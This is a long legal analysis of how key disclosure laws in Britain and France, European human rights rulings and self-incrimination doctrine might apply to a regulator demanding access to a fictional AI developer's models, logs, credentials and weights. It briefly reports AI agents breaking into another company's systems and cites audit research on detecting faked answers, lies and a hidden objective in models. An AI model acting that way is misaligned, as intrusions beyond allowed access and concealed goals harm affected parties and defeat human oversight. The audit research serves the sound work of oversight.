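# Compelled Access to AI Systems: Key Disclosure Laws and the Fifth Amendment as Precedents

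## What a regulator would be asking for, and the legal terms needed

Compelled access to an AI system means legally forcing a developer to open a model, or the records about it, to a public authority. The law on this is new, but an older body of law deals with a similar problem, in which police seize an encrypted phone or disk and want its owner to open it. Britain, France and Australia, among others, have key disclosure laws, which punish people who refuse to hand over a key or the readable data it protects. A key here means a password, code or other data that opens a system or makes encrypted data readable. The United States has no general key disclosure statute, and its courts apply the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution, which bars the state from forcing anyone to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. The question is how much of this law, which developed around suspects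 and their devices, applies when a regulator seeks access from an AI company.

Outsiders already examine AI models, but mostly on terms that the developers set. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the break-in. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the researchers had seven agreed questions to answer, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. A regulator with legal powers might get better terms, but it would first have to say exactly what it wants.

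### One developer and five demands

Larkfield is a fictional developer. It sells access to one model, the deployed model, in Britain, France, Australia and the United States. Its staff also use a stronger model that it has not released, the internal model. Both run on rented cloud servers. Larkfield has told the public that the internal model passed its safety tests, and a regulator wants to check. It demands:

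1. an account on the deployed model;
2. the access that an employee has to the internal model;
3. the key to the encrypted logs of the safety tests;
4. the master credential to the system that hosts both models;
5. a copy of the internal model's weights.

The account in demand 1 is a model credential, meaning an account, token or permission that lets its holder query or inspect an AI model. With it, the regulator could query the deployed model and read the answers, as any customer does. Larkfield would not have to reveal an existing secret, because it could issue a new account. The account would normally work through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that an API can check who is making a request and limit what each user can access.

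Even so, an account can reveal some information about the model. Goyal and colleagues collect research in which outsiders used ordinary API access to infer a model's features, extract its training data and train other models on its answers. Attackers may also steal the account's credentials. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An account also limits what the regulator can learn. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the guardrails on a released model can hide its capabilities, and that caps on queries can leave too few answers for sound statistics.

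Demand 2 concerns the model that the public cannot see, and companies have already given outsiders this kind of access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them. Some months earlier, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

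The argument for this much access is that tests of the finished product come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An evaluator with only a customer account can't see the internal use, the monitoring or the procedures.

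An employee's access is correspondingly riskier. It may include a version of the model without safety training, which, as Charnock and colleagues warn, a malicious evaluator could use for a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works for several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Larkfield could meet demand 2 without revealing anyone's password by opening new accounts that expire on a set date and reach only what the inspectors need. But it would have to show the inspectors trade secrets, and the dispute would then be about what they may publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

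The logs in demand 3 hold the test prompts, the model's replies and reasoning, and the actions it took with software tools. Reading them requires an audit key, meaning a key that decrypts or authenticates a developer's stored logs, test results or other audit records. A regulator with this key could read everything Larkfield encrypts under it, including tests outside the inquiry and tests Larkfield has yet to run. In some systems the same secret both creates and checks the seal that authenticates a record, so anyone holding it could also forge entries. Larkfield can avoid both risks by decrypting the relevant logs itself and delivering them in readable form. The regulator would probably gain nothing by turning to the cloud company. Lu explains that customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep their own encryption keys, in which case the cloud company cannot read what it stores.

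The master credential in demand 4 overrides every other account on the hosting system. Larkfield has split it among five employees, and three must act together to use it, so it would take three refusals to defeat the demand. Anyone who held the whole credential could copy the weights, read customers' conversations, switch off safety filters, lock Larkfield out or shut both models down. Handing it over would mean giving up a secret that protects most of Larkfield's other secrets. Larkfield could instead offer to have three holders log in and carry out a particular step while an inspector watches. A regulator should also check that such a credential exists. According to Lu, operators of Amazon's confidential computing system can do maintenance only through a limited set of APIs, none of which gives access to customer data.

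Demand 5 is for the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards without Larkfield's help or knowledge, and no later court order can reliably recover the copy. The weights are both the secret and the thing demanded. The regulator may still have a reason to ask for them. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, thinks reproducing a test may require access to the weights. But evaluators can do much of the same work without a copy, through an API or on site, as Charnock and colleagues describe, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

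### What querying a model leaves out

A language model turns the text it receives into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation, and ends with a score for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The numbers inside the layers are its activations, or internal state, and they change with every question. The weights stay fixed and determine how each layer calculates. A customer normally sees only the resulting text.

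Researchers call the customer's view black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current outside evaluations. Researchers call the fuller views grey-box and white-box access, but they define these terms differently. For Charnock and colleagues, grey-box access includes the word scores and some activations, and white-box access means a full view of the internals plus the ability to retrain the model however the evaluator likes. Neither requires a copy of the weights. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), by contrast, white-box access means possession of the weights and training data, while grey-box access covers the logs, the prompts in force and the record of an agent's actions. So a statute that granted "white-box access" without defining it would leave open whether the regulator could make demand 5.

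How much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model depends on the audit task. Goyal and colleagues tested this on three tasks. For each, they trained a probe, a small neural network that performs the audit, and varied its depth of access to the model, its number of queries and its size.

Queries were nearly enough for the fairness probe, which estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. Access to the internals improved the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries could improve it by as much as 0.10. This is expected, since the quantity is a difference between average outputs. But queries may miss other forms of bias. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, altered chosen concepts inside language models that were making simulated high-stakes decisions. They found that the models relied substantially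 on protected attributes even where black-box tests suggested little or no bias. Whether a model relies on a protected attribute is a separate question from whether its average outputs differ between groups, and a regulator may care about both.

The task closest to the position of a regulator who distrusts Larkfield was detecting faked answers. The simulated developer took a query and reported the model's response to a different input. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it had. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, the score rose by 0.08 once the probe saw the number behind the prediction, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. These were tiny classifiers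 with five inputs, and a paragraph of text reveals far more than a yes or a no, so the failure at the lowest level of access is weak evidence about what a regulator could detect through a chatbot account. But with a chatbot too, whoever controls the interface chooses what comes through it, and many layers of activations are harder to fake than one answer.

The third task was to detect whether a reply was a lie, using four real language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to a hidden layer scored 0.90. Probes trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, and those with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the single layer closest to the output. The average score for probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when they were tested on kinds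 of lie that were not in their training data, and on one kind it was close to guessing. Access to a model's internal activations would therefore not give a regulator a general lie detector.

These experiments did not require the auditor to take the weights away, since Larkfield could compute the same activations on its own machines and show them to the auditor. The best evidence for requiring more access is an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective and a team with API access did not. That exercise did not separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, or test whether supervised work on the developer's premises would have done as well.

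### A key, readable data or a supervised look

Larkfield could answer demand 3 in three ways, and the laws discussed in later sections treat them differently. If Larkfield hands over the key, the regulator can open whatever the key opens, at any time. Larkfield can regain control only by changing the key and re-encrypting its records.

If Larkfield hands over readable data, the regulator sees only what Larkfield delivers. With some kinds of encryption, the regulator can prove that the text is genuine by encrypting it again and comparing the result with the sealed original, but this does not prove that the delivery is complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) ran into this problem at OpenAI, which supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The researchers noted gaps in their second report, and OpenAI then invited them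 back and provided a more comprehensive set. A regulator facing a less willing company would need a legal means of finding out what was missing.

Under supervised access, the material stays on Larkfield's systems. Inspectors read logs or query the internal model there, and Larkfield can record each step and prevent copying. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Supervised access keeps secrets safer, but it also lets the company see what the inspectors are interested in.

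### Orders, refusals and who receives them

A regulator usually uses an information request, which is a written demand, made under a statute, that a company supply specified information by a set date. The regulator often does not need a judge's approval or a suspicion of wrongdoing, and the statute commonly sets a fine for refusing or giving false answers.

A subpoena is an order to testify or to produce documents or things. English courts now mostly call it a "witness summons". In the United States, lawyers in a case, grand juries and many agencies can obtain or issue one, usually without a judge first reviewing the reasons. The recipient searches for the material and can ask a court to cancel or narrow the order. If the recipient ignores an agency's subpoena, the agency normally has to go to court to enforce it.

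A warrant lets officers carry out a search themselves. A judge or magistrate who finds sufficient grounds authorises them to enter a place and to search it or take things away, and they can break down the door if nobody opens it. Encryption is harder to get past. A warrant might get the regulator the disks that hold Larkfield's encrypted test logs, but the logs would still be unreadable without the key, and key disclosure laws fill that gap.

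Contempt of court is disobeying a court's order. A judge may fine or jail people until they obey, which American lawyers call civil contempt, or punish them for having disobeyed, which is criminal contempt. Ignoring a regulator's letter is contempt only if a court has ordered compliance, though it may carry other penalties. Under a key disclosure law, by contrast, refusing to comply is typically an offence in itself, so prosecutors can charge it like any other offence.

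It also matters who receives the demand. The state may prosecute a criminal suspect and, if the suspect is a human being, imprison them. Suspects can generally stay silent under questioning, and the privilege against self-incrimination is their right not to be forced to give evidence that could help convict them. A regulated company must often keep records and show them to inspectors, even when nobody suspects it of a crime. The usual sanctions are fines or the loss of permission to operate. Larkfield is a regulated company, but demand 4 can succeed only if three particular employees act, and any of them might fear prosecution for what the regulator would then find.

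## The British duty to disclose a key or readable data

Britain's key disclosure law is Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*. It covers protected data, meaning electronic data that nobody can readily open or understand without a key. An authority that has lawfully obtained such data can serve a written "section 49 notice" on a person it believes has the key. The recipient must disclose the data in readable form or, in some cases, the key itself, and commits a crime by knowingly failing to do so. The interior ministry's code of practice, *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (Home Office, 2018), sets out how officials should use the power, and courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

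### What an authority needs before it can serve a notice

Section 49 applies only to protected data that has lawfully come into someone's possession, or is likely to. Part III does not itself give anyone a right to collect data. A regulator would normally rely on a statutory power to seize, inspect or search, or on a company's statutory duty to supply information. The data may also come from interception, surveillance or similar powers. Only the police, the intelligence services, the National Crime Agency and the tax authority may rely on any other lawful means.

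The word "likely" allows an authority to act before it has the data. According to the Home Office, investigators who expect to find encrypted data can ask for permission to serve a notice when they apply for the search warrant. A regulator could likewise prepare a notice before Larkfield delivered its logs, but it would need another law to compel their delivery.

Who gives permission depends on how the authority got the data. Under Schedule 2 to the Act, a regulator that got the data under a statutory power without a warrant needs a judge's written permission. In England and Wales this comes from a circuit judge, in Northern Ireland from a county court judge, and in Scotland from a sheriff. The regulator must also be the kind of body that was entitled to obtain or receive the data. If the data came from a search under a judge's or magistrate's warrant, the warrant can include the permission,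 or anyone with the judicial power to issue such a warrant can give permission later. The police need only a superintendent's approval for material they seize under a statutory power without a warrant. The Home Office also requires every authority to get written advice first from the National Technical Assistance Centre, a government body that helps investigators with decryption, or from another approved public body.

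Whoever has permission must then believe, on reasonable grounds, that somebody has the key and that the authority has no other reasonably practicable way to get the data in readable form. The demand must be proportionate to its aim and necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime, for the country's economic well-being, or for a public authority to carry out its statutory functions. The Home Office reads the economic ground as covering only interests that bear on national security.

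In judging necessity, officials should consider whether the person with the key has declined to help, or would decline. So a regulator should normally ask Larkfield to decrypt the logs before it goes to a judge. The notice must describe the data, state the ground for it, explain what the recipient has to disclose and allow a reasonable time to comply.

### When readable data is enough

A recipient who has both the data and the key must produce the data in readable form. Larkfield could decrypt the logs on its own machines and keep the key, although section 50 also lets it hand over the key instead. Recipients who cannot produce readable data, because they lack the data or another necessary key, must disclose whatever key they have. Those who no longer have the key must disclose any information that would help the authority find the key or read the data without it.

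To insist on the key, the authority needs a further direction under section 51. The person giving the direction must believe that, without it, special circumstances would defeat the purpose of the notice. They must also weigh what other information the key would unlock and how the demand could harm the recipient's business. In police cases, a chief officer has to approve the direction, and the police must report it within seven days to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of such powers.

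The Home Office gives examples of when an authority might demand the key itself: it doubts the recipient's integrity, an earlier disclosure was demonstrably incomplete, or the holders of a divided key cannot act together. A regulator that caught Larkfield leaving out failed tests would have a reasonable case for demanding the audit key. But the Home Office expects investigators to use this power mainly against individuals under investigation. For businesses, it prefers the ordinary decryption process, which a competent employee can run while an investigator supervises.

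Even after a direction, a recipient with several suitable keys can choose which to disclose, and needs to disclose only enough to open the data covered by the notice. This gives developers a reason to encrypt each test run under its own key. Larkfield could then hand over the keys to the runs under inquiry and keep the others.

Section 49 also exempts any key that its holder intends only for generating electronic signatures and has never used for anything else. The Act's definition of a signature is broad enough to cover a digital seal that shows where a record came from or whether anyone has altered it. So if Larkfield kept one key for encrypting its logs and another only for sealing them, a notice could require it to disclose the first but not the second. The regulator could then read the logs without being able to forge them. If Larkfield used one key for both purposes, that key would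 not be exempt.

### Serving a company, secrecy and punishment

Under Part III, a company possesses the keys that people under its control hold for it. When a company and its employee both possess a key, the authority must normally serve the notice on a senior officer, such as a director, manager or company secretary. It can serve a more junior person if it cannot practicably reach anyone senior, or if serving a senior officer would defeat the purpose, for instance because that officer is a suspect. Larkfield's engineers would therefore not usually be the first to receive a notice.

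The Home Office also tells authorities to consult a company beforehand about disruption, security and cost, unless that would prejudice the investigation. Before demanding a key from a financial firm, they must notify the Financial Conduct Authority, which can raise concerns about the effect on markets and consumers. A government worried about leaked model weights could add a similar step for AI developers.

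Some notices require the recipient, and anyone else who learns of the notice, to keep it secret. Breaking this secrecy requirement carries up to five years in prison. A notice can include the requirement only where the police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority or the intelligence services have the data or are likely to get it, so an ordinary regulator acting alone could not impose it on Larkfield. The recipient of a secret notice can still consult a lawyer. According to the Home Office, they can also cancel a key after disclosing it, provided they do not reveal why.

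Section 55 requires an authority that receives a key to have arrangements to use it only on data for which it could have served a notice, keep the number of copies and users to a minimum, store the key securely and destroy its records of the key when it no longer needs them. The Home Office recommends keeping keys off any networked computer and behind enough locks that nobody can reach them alone. Larkfield could sue for loss if the authority broke these duties, but damages would be a poor remedy if a thief had used the key to copy the internal model.

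The maximum sentence for knowingly failing to comply is normally two years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term rises to five years if the grounds in the notice include national security or the detection of certain offences involving indecent images of children. In the lower courts the limit is six months. Larkfield could only be fined, but a director who had personally received a notice could go to prison.

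### Notices for regulators that suspect no crime

The last ground in section 49 is the most useful to an AI regulator. It covers notices necessary to secure the effective exercise or proper performance of "any statutory power or statutory duty" by any public authority. Suppose Parliament gave a regulator the duty to check developers' public safety claims. If the regulator received Larkfield's logs encrypted, it could argue that it needed them in readable form to do its job, even if it did not suspect Larkfield of any offence. The application must identify the power or duty, so a body that relied only on voluntary commitments or government policy could not use this ground.

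Such a regulator may find it harder to show that it had no other practicable way to get readable data. If its own statute already let it order Larkfield to supply readable records, a judge might ask why it had not done so. Part III would help most if the regulator could collect records but had no power to order decryption, or if it had given such an order and Larkfield had refused.

In *R v S and A* (2008), the leading case on Part III, the Court of Appeal described necessity as limited to national security, crime and economic well-being, although it had just quoted the Act's words about statutory functions. The notices in that case relied on national security and crime, so this description did not affect the result. The Act's wording is clear enough that it should prevail, but a developer's lawyers would probably cite the case.

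### Testing the five demands

Section 56 defines a key as "any key, code, password, algorithm or other data" that allows access to electronic data or helps to make it intelligible. The definition also covers access to unencrypted data, such as files in a locked account. The Home Office's examples of keys include plastic cards, fingerprints, remembered phrases and proprietary software. A model credential that opens stored files would therefore probably qualify.

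The duty is harder to apply to a credential that only lets its holder query a model. The answers do not exist until someone asks, and the user never sees the weights from which the model computes them. A regulator could argue that the model is electronic data and that querying it is a form of access, but the notice would still have to describe protected data that the regulator had or was likely to get.

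If no other law lets the regulator seize, inspect or demand anything from Larkfield, all five demands fail, because there is no protected data for a notice to cover. Suppose instead that a statute requires Larkfield to hand over its safety-test records, and Larkfield has delivered the logs encrypted.

Demand 3, for the key to those logs, is then close to the situation Parliament wrote Part III to address. The regulator has the data, Larkfield has the key, and a judge could permit a notice. Larkfield could still provide readable logs instead of the key unless the regulator also obtained a direction for the key. The notice would not cover logs that the regulator neither held nor was likely to obtain, even if the same key opened them.

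Demand 1, for an account on the deployed model, fails because it would require Larkfield to create something new. A section 49 notice requires people to disclose keys they already have, not to open accounts or build a means of access, although separate British notices can require some firms to maintain a technical capability. The regulator could instead get an account by becoming a customer.

Demand 2, for an employee's access to the internal model, mostly fails for the same reason. An employee's existing password may be a key to stored reports and messages, but the regulator does not yet hold those records. Even if it had a right to them, Larkfield could deliver them in readable form and would not have to give inspectors an account or let them experiment with the model.

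The master credential that demand 4 seeks is a key. The definition covers keys that work only in combination, so each employee's share would also be a key. The Home Office suggests serving separate notices on the holders of a divided key, or one notice on a holder who agrees to seek the others' help, though the rule about senior officers would still apply. But the demand fails because the regulator does not hold the customer conversations, weights and other data that the credential opens. Larkfield could offer a narrower key for the logs that the regulator does hold.

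Demand 5 fails because the weights are the data and the regulator has no copy. If the police had used a search warrant to seize a disk containing the encrypted weights, a notice could require Larkfield to make them readable, but the warrant would have supplied the data. Nobody has locked or scrambled the recorded activations to protect them, so a regulator would have a weak argument for calling the weights a key on the ground that they are an "algorithm" that makes the activations intelligible. That argument would also turn almost any software into a key to its own output.

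A power to inspect Larkfield's servers could change these results. Under section 56, people possess any information inside something they have a statutory power to inspect, even if they never take it away. The Home Office discusses this rule in relation to keys, but the Act applies it to information generally. The regulator could argue that it possessed everything on the servers, including the weights, once it had begun an inspection. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument for rented cloud servers, some of which may be abroad. If it did, Larkfield's main defence to demands 4 and 5 would be that they were disproportionate.

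### *R v S and A* and self-incrimination

Prosecutors accused S and A of helping a man to break a control order, an anti-terrorism measure that required him to live at an address in Leicestershire. In September 2007 police entered premises in Sheffield and found S alone in a room with a computer. Someone appeared to have typed part of the key to an encrypted file. Police also found encrypted material on equipment from S's home in London and on a disc from A's address. Both men refused to comply with section 49 notices, and prosecutors charged them for refusing. The men asked the trial judge to halt those charges, arguing that the notices violated their privilege against self-incrimination. The judge declined, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him.

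The Court of Appeal first distinguished a key from a person's knowledge of it. In *Saunders v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights had held that the privilege does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples or documents obtained under a warrant. The Court of Appeal put encryption keys in this category, even when they exist only in a suspect's memory. It compared them to the key to a locked drawer, which is neutral whatever the drawer contains.

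However, knowing the key can be incriminating. If a computer contains indecent images of children, its owner's knowledge of the password helps to show that he knowingly possessed them. The court therefore accepted that a notice may engage the privilege, but only if the data turns out to be incriminating. It called the extent to which the privilege is engaged "very limited". This understates the problem, because a suspect with incriminating data is the person who most needs the privilege.

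The court then held that any interference was proportionate. The police already had the data lawfully, and the notices required only the key, with no further questions. The purposes were national security and the detection of crime. The trial judge could also exclude evidence of the data, the key or the defendant's knowledge of it if using it would be unfair. Because exclusion is at the judge's discretion, a suspect must disclose the key before finding out whether the evidence will be excluded.

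Several of these reasons would support demand 3. Larkfield's logs already exist, the regulator has them, and a judge would have considered the notice. But a regulator checking a safety claim could not rely on national security or crime, and would have to show that its own purpose justified the interference. The decision gives less support to making an employee log in, run tests and explain the results, because that goes well beyond supplying a key. How far a British company can claim the privilege for itself is a separate question.

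### How often authorities use the power

The published statistics reveal little about how well the threat of prosecution works. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) counts 363,656 warrants and authorisations across all the powers it covers in its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The report's breakdown by type has no line for section 49 notices, so it does not show how many notices were served, how many recipients refused or how many people were convicted. The underlying records should exist, because the Home Office requires each authority to keep a central record of its applications, its notices and whether recipients complied, and to let IPCO inspect it.

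## The French offence of refusing a decryption method, and European human rights law

Article 434-15-2 of the French Criminal Code applies only in criminal investigations, whereas a British regulator can, in principle, use a key disclosure notice simply to do its job. The French article led to the European Court of Human Rights' first ruling directly on compelled decryption, *Minteh v. France*, in May 2026. The ruling matters in Britain too, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds both countries.

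### What Article 434-15-2 punishes

The article makes it an offence to refuse to disclose or use the *convention secrète de déchiffrement* (secret decryption method) of a "cryptographic means". In practice the method is a key, and a cryptographic means is any hardware or software that converts data with secret keys or decrypts it. The defendant must know the key, and investigators must suspect that the cryptographic means was used to prepare, facilitate or commit a *crime* or a *délit*, the two most serious of France's three classes of offence. A judicial authority must also have instructed the defendant to disclose or use the key, under the parts of the Code of Criminal Procedure that govern police inquiries and investigations by judges.

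The last condition can be met without a judge, because French law counts prosecutors as judicial authorities and a police officer working under a prosecutor can make the demand when interviewing a suspect. The officer must, however, warn the suspect that refusal may be an offence. The Cour de cassation (2020), France's highest court for criminal cases, held that a request without this warning is not an instruction.

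The maximum penalty for a person is three years in prison and a fine of €270,000. It rises to five years and €450,000 if disclosing or using the key would have prevented an offence or limited its consequences. The article applies to "anyone" who knows the key, including suspects. Under the Code's general rules, a company is liable for offences that its managers or other representatives commit on its behalf. Its maximum fine is five times a person's, or €1.35 million for the basic offence and €2.25 million for the aggravated one. Either sum is small for a large AI developer, so the threat of prison for its managers would probably matter more.

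A defendant named Malek B. challenged the article before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which decides whether French statutes comply with the constitution. The Council upheld it in *Décision n° 2018-696 QPC du 30 mars 2018* (2018), reasoning that the article is not meant to obtain a confession and does not presume guilt. Investigators must establish that the suspect knows the key and that the suspected device or software has processed some data. The Council said this data exists independently of the suspect's will because it is already stored on a medium.

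Phone passcodes caused more difficulty, because a passcode may only unlock a screen. An appeal court in Douai twice acquitted a man who had refused to give his. The second time, it reasoned that the code only gave access to data and applications, which might or might not be encrypted. The full bench of the Cour de cassation (2022) rejected this reasoning and defined a key as any software or other information that makes it possible to decrypt data, whether stored or in transit. A passcode therefore counts as a key if the phone has built-in encryption and the code decrypts at least some of the contents. The trial court has to check this. Most phones now have such encryption, according to *French court rules that refusing to disclose a mobile passcode*, by Fair Trials, a group that campaigns for defendants' rights. The French definition is still narrower than the British one, which includes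 passwords to unencrypted data.

### Evidence that exists independently of the suspect's will

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights has long treated the privilege against self-incrimination as part of that guarantee, although the article does not mention it. In *Funke v. France* (1993), customs officers had a man fined for failing to produce foreign bank statements that they believed existed but were not certain about. The Court found that France had violated his right not to incriminate himself.

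*Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996) concerned spoken answers. Government inspectors investigating a company takeover had compelled Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer their questions, and prosecutors used his answers at his trial. The Court again found a violation, but it made an exception for material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as breath samples. The English judges later applied this exception in *R v S and A*.

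The two rulings are hard to reconcile, since Funke's bank statements, if there were any, also existed independently of his will. *Saunders* is still encouraging for regulators, because the Court objected to prosecutors' use of the answers, not to the inspectors' power to demand them. In later cases the Court has said that the privilege applies only if the state uses compulsion and the person faces, or can expect, a criminal charge. The Court decides for itself what counts as criminal, so a heavy regulatory fine may qualify.

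French police stopped Lamin Minteh in November 2017 for driving without a seatbelt. They found a mobile phone, a block of cannabis resin and €6,680 in cash with traces of cocaine and cannabis on it. They later found three more phones at his home. In custody, without a lawyer, he declined to give the passcodes, even after an officer warned him that refusing was an additional offence. The investigators gave up trying to read the phones, and the French courts convicted him of drug offences on the other evidence.

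The courts also convicted him under Article 434-15-2. The appeal court inferred from the cash and the cannabis that he had used a phone for dealing, without citing anything on the phone or any call records. It therefore interpreted the required link between device and offence loosely. His four-year sentence on appeal covered all the offences together, so it is unclear how much of it was for the refusal.

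In *Minteh v. France* (2026), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected Minteh's self-incrimination complaint as "manifestly ill-founded". This was a decision on admissibility, not a judgment on the merits. The judges accepted that the threat of a further charge was compulsion and that Minteh was facing criminal proceedings. But they considered that the police wanted the passcodes only to reach the data, so the question was whether the data existed independently of his will.

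The Court held that it did. The police already had the phones, whereas in *Funke* the authorities could get the information only by forcing the man to supply it. The Court added that forensic techniques could have given the police access without Minteh's help. It did not matter to the Court that the investigators had chosen not to use them, or that Minteh had bought the phones and taken the photographs on them. Since the privilege did not apply to the data, the Court did not consider whether the procedure had been fair enough to preserve the privilege's "very essence".

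The Court discussed the French safeguards in a separate part of the decision, on the right to remain silent. It relied on the involvement of a judicial authority, the warning to the suspect, and the need to show both that the device had played a part in the offence and that the suspect knew the key. Minteh had argued that a French prosecutor is not independent enough to count as a judicial authority, but the Court did not address this argument. The European Union's Court of Justice is stricter. It held in 2024 that, except in urgent cases, a judge or an independent body must approve police access to phone data beforehand. Minteh also complained that French law gave his private data too little protection, but the Strasbourg court did not decide this complaint because he had not raised it properly in the French courts.

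### Objections to *Minteh*

In *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Javier Escobar Veas criticises the decision. He thinks the Court confused what the police ultimately wanted with what they demanded, a code that existed only in Minteh's mind. Giving the code would have shown that Minteh knew it, which can itself be incriminating, as the English judges accepted in *R v S and A*. US courts also recognise that handing something over can communicate facts. Escobar Veas asks how making a suspect reveal a password differs from making him say where he hid the murder weapon.

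Chini's *Suspects can be obliged to give up access code to phone* reports that, according to Belgium's highest court, the privilege against self-incrimination exists to exclude false statements made under duress, and disclosing a passcode cannot produce one. Police can check a passcode by trying it, but they can also check a suspect's directions to a hidden knife, and that hardly makes it acceptable to force him to give them.

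Under Article 434-15-2, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the key, so a suspect who discloses it should be telling them only what they could already show. But a court tests that proof only when the suspect refuses and goes on trial, so someone who complies may supply a link that the police did not have. A rule against using the act of disclosure as evidence would solve this problem and still let prosecutors use the data. The article contains no such rule, and the Court did not ask for one.

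This objection is weak when the demand is for Larkfield's audit key. Nobody doubts that Larkfield controls its own test logs, so producing the key would reveal almost nothing beyond the logs' contents. The objection would matter more for an engineer whom prosecutors suspected of falsifying the logs, because knowing the key would help show that the engineer could open them.

Escobar Veas also objects to the Court's point about forensic techniques, because nobody had proved that the police could have opened these phones and modern encryption sometimes defeats specialist tools. French authorities may appoint outside experts to decrypt data, under a provision that French Business Law reproduces, but the experts may not succeed. A more serious objection is that if the privilege depends on whether the state can access the data without the suspect's help, it will protect less as the tools improve.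 He gives the example of technology that reads thoughts, which by this logic would leave the privilege with nothing to protect.

The Court could have reached the same result without this point. The data was already recorded on phones that the police held, whether or not anyone could crack them. The Constitutional Council had upheld the article without mentioning forensic tools. If later judges rely only on the fact that the data was already recorded, the privilege will not vary with technology, and a suspect's unrecorded thoughts will remain protected.

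Until they do, a developer such as Larkfield could use the Court's remark to argue that no expert could break its encryption, so its logs, unlike Minteh's phones, could not be read without its help. *Minteh* does not rule this argument out, though it would be odd if companies gained a stronger privilege by buying better encryption.

It is also unclear how much depends on whether the authorities already have the data. Escobar Veas cites *Allen v. United Kingdom* and *Van Weerelt v. Netherlands*, in which the Court found no violation although tax authorities had compelled people to submit documents the authorities did not have. He would ask instead whether the state is compelling defendants to take an active part in building the case against themselves. In Fair Trials' *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones*, Anna Pivaty proposes a similar test based on whether the suspect must perform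 a mental and voluntary act that lets the authorities reach evidence they otherwise could not. Both tests would protect a memorised passcode. Taken literally, they would also protect a taxpayer who had to find and hand over bank statements, and much ordinary regulation relies on such duties.

### Larkfield in France

A French regulator that only wanted to check Larkfield's public safety claim could not use Article 434-15-2, because it would have no suspected offence and would not be a judicial authority. Suppose instead that prosecutors have seized the encrypted logs and suspect Larkfield of deceiving customers by announcing that the internal model had passed its tests.

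Demand 3, for the audit key, could then succeed if prosecutors connected the encryption to the deception. The link would be plain if Larkfield had encrypted failed results to hide them, but weak if it routinely encrypted all its records, though a court that reasoned as loosely as the one in *Minteh* might accept even a weak link. Larkfield could presumably comply by decrypting the logs itself, because the article covers using a key as well as disclosing it. But unlike the British Act, the article does not set out when the authorities may insist on the key.

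The article is a weaker basis for the other demands. It does not support demands 1 and 2 insofar as they require new accounts, because an account that only lets its holder query a model decrypts nothing. The master credential in demand 4 might count as a key if it decrypts stored data, but Larkfield has divided it among five employees, and no one can decrypt anything with only one share. The British definition expressly includes keys that work only in combination, but a French court would have to decide whether one share is information that makes decryption possible. Demand 5 is for the weights, which are data, and the article gives no one the power to collect data.

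A new statute could give a regulator wider powers, and human rights law would limit those powers if Larkfield or its staff risked prosecution. Even if companies can claim the privilege, Larkfield would struggle to claim it for the logs or the weights, because both existed before the regulator asked for them. It could cite *Funke* if the regulator did not yet have them. But the customs officers in *Funke* were unsure whether there was anything to find, whereas Larkfield has told the public that it ran the tests.

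None of these cases concerned a machine that produces new text on demand. Larkfield could argue that because the model's answers to a regulator's future questions do not exist yet, they cannot exist independently of anyone's will. But *Saunders* left breath samples unprotected, even though a breath sample does not exist until the suspect breathes out. The deciding factor seems to be whether the suspect chooses what the evidence will show. When an inspector types a question, the model calculates the answer from its weights, and nobody at Larkfield composes it. The answer is therefore more like a laboratory's reading of a blood sample than a suspect's reply to a question.

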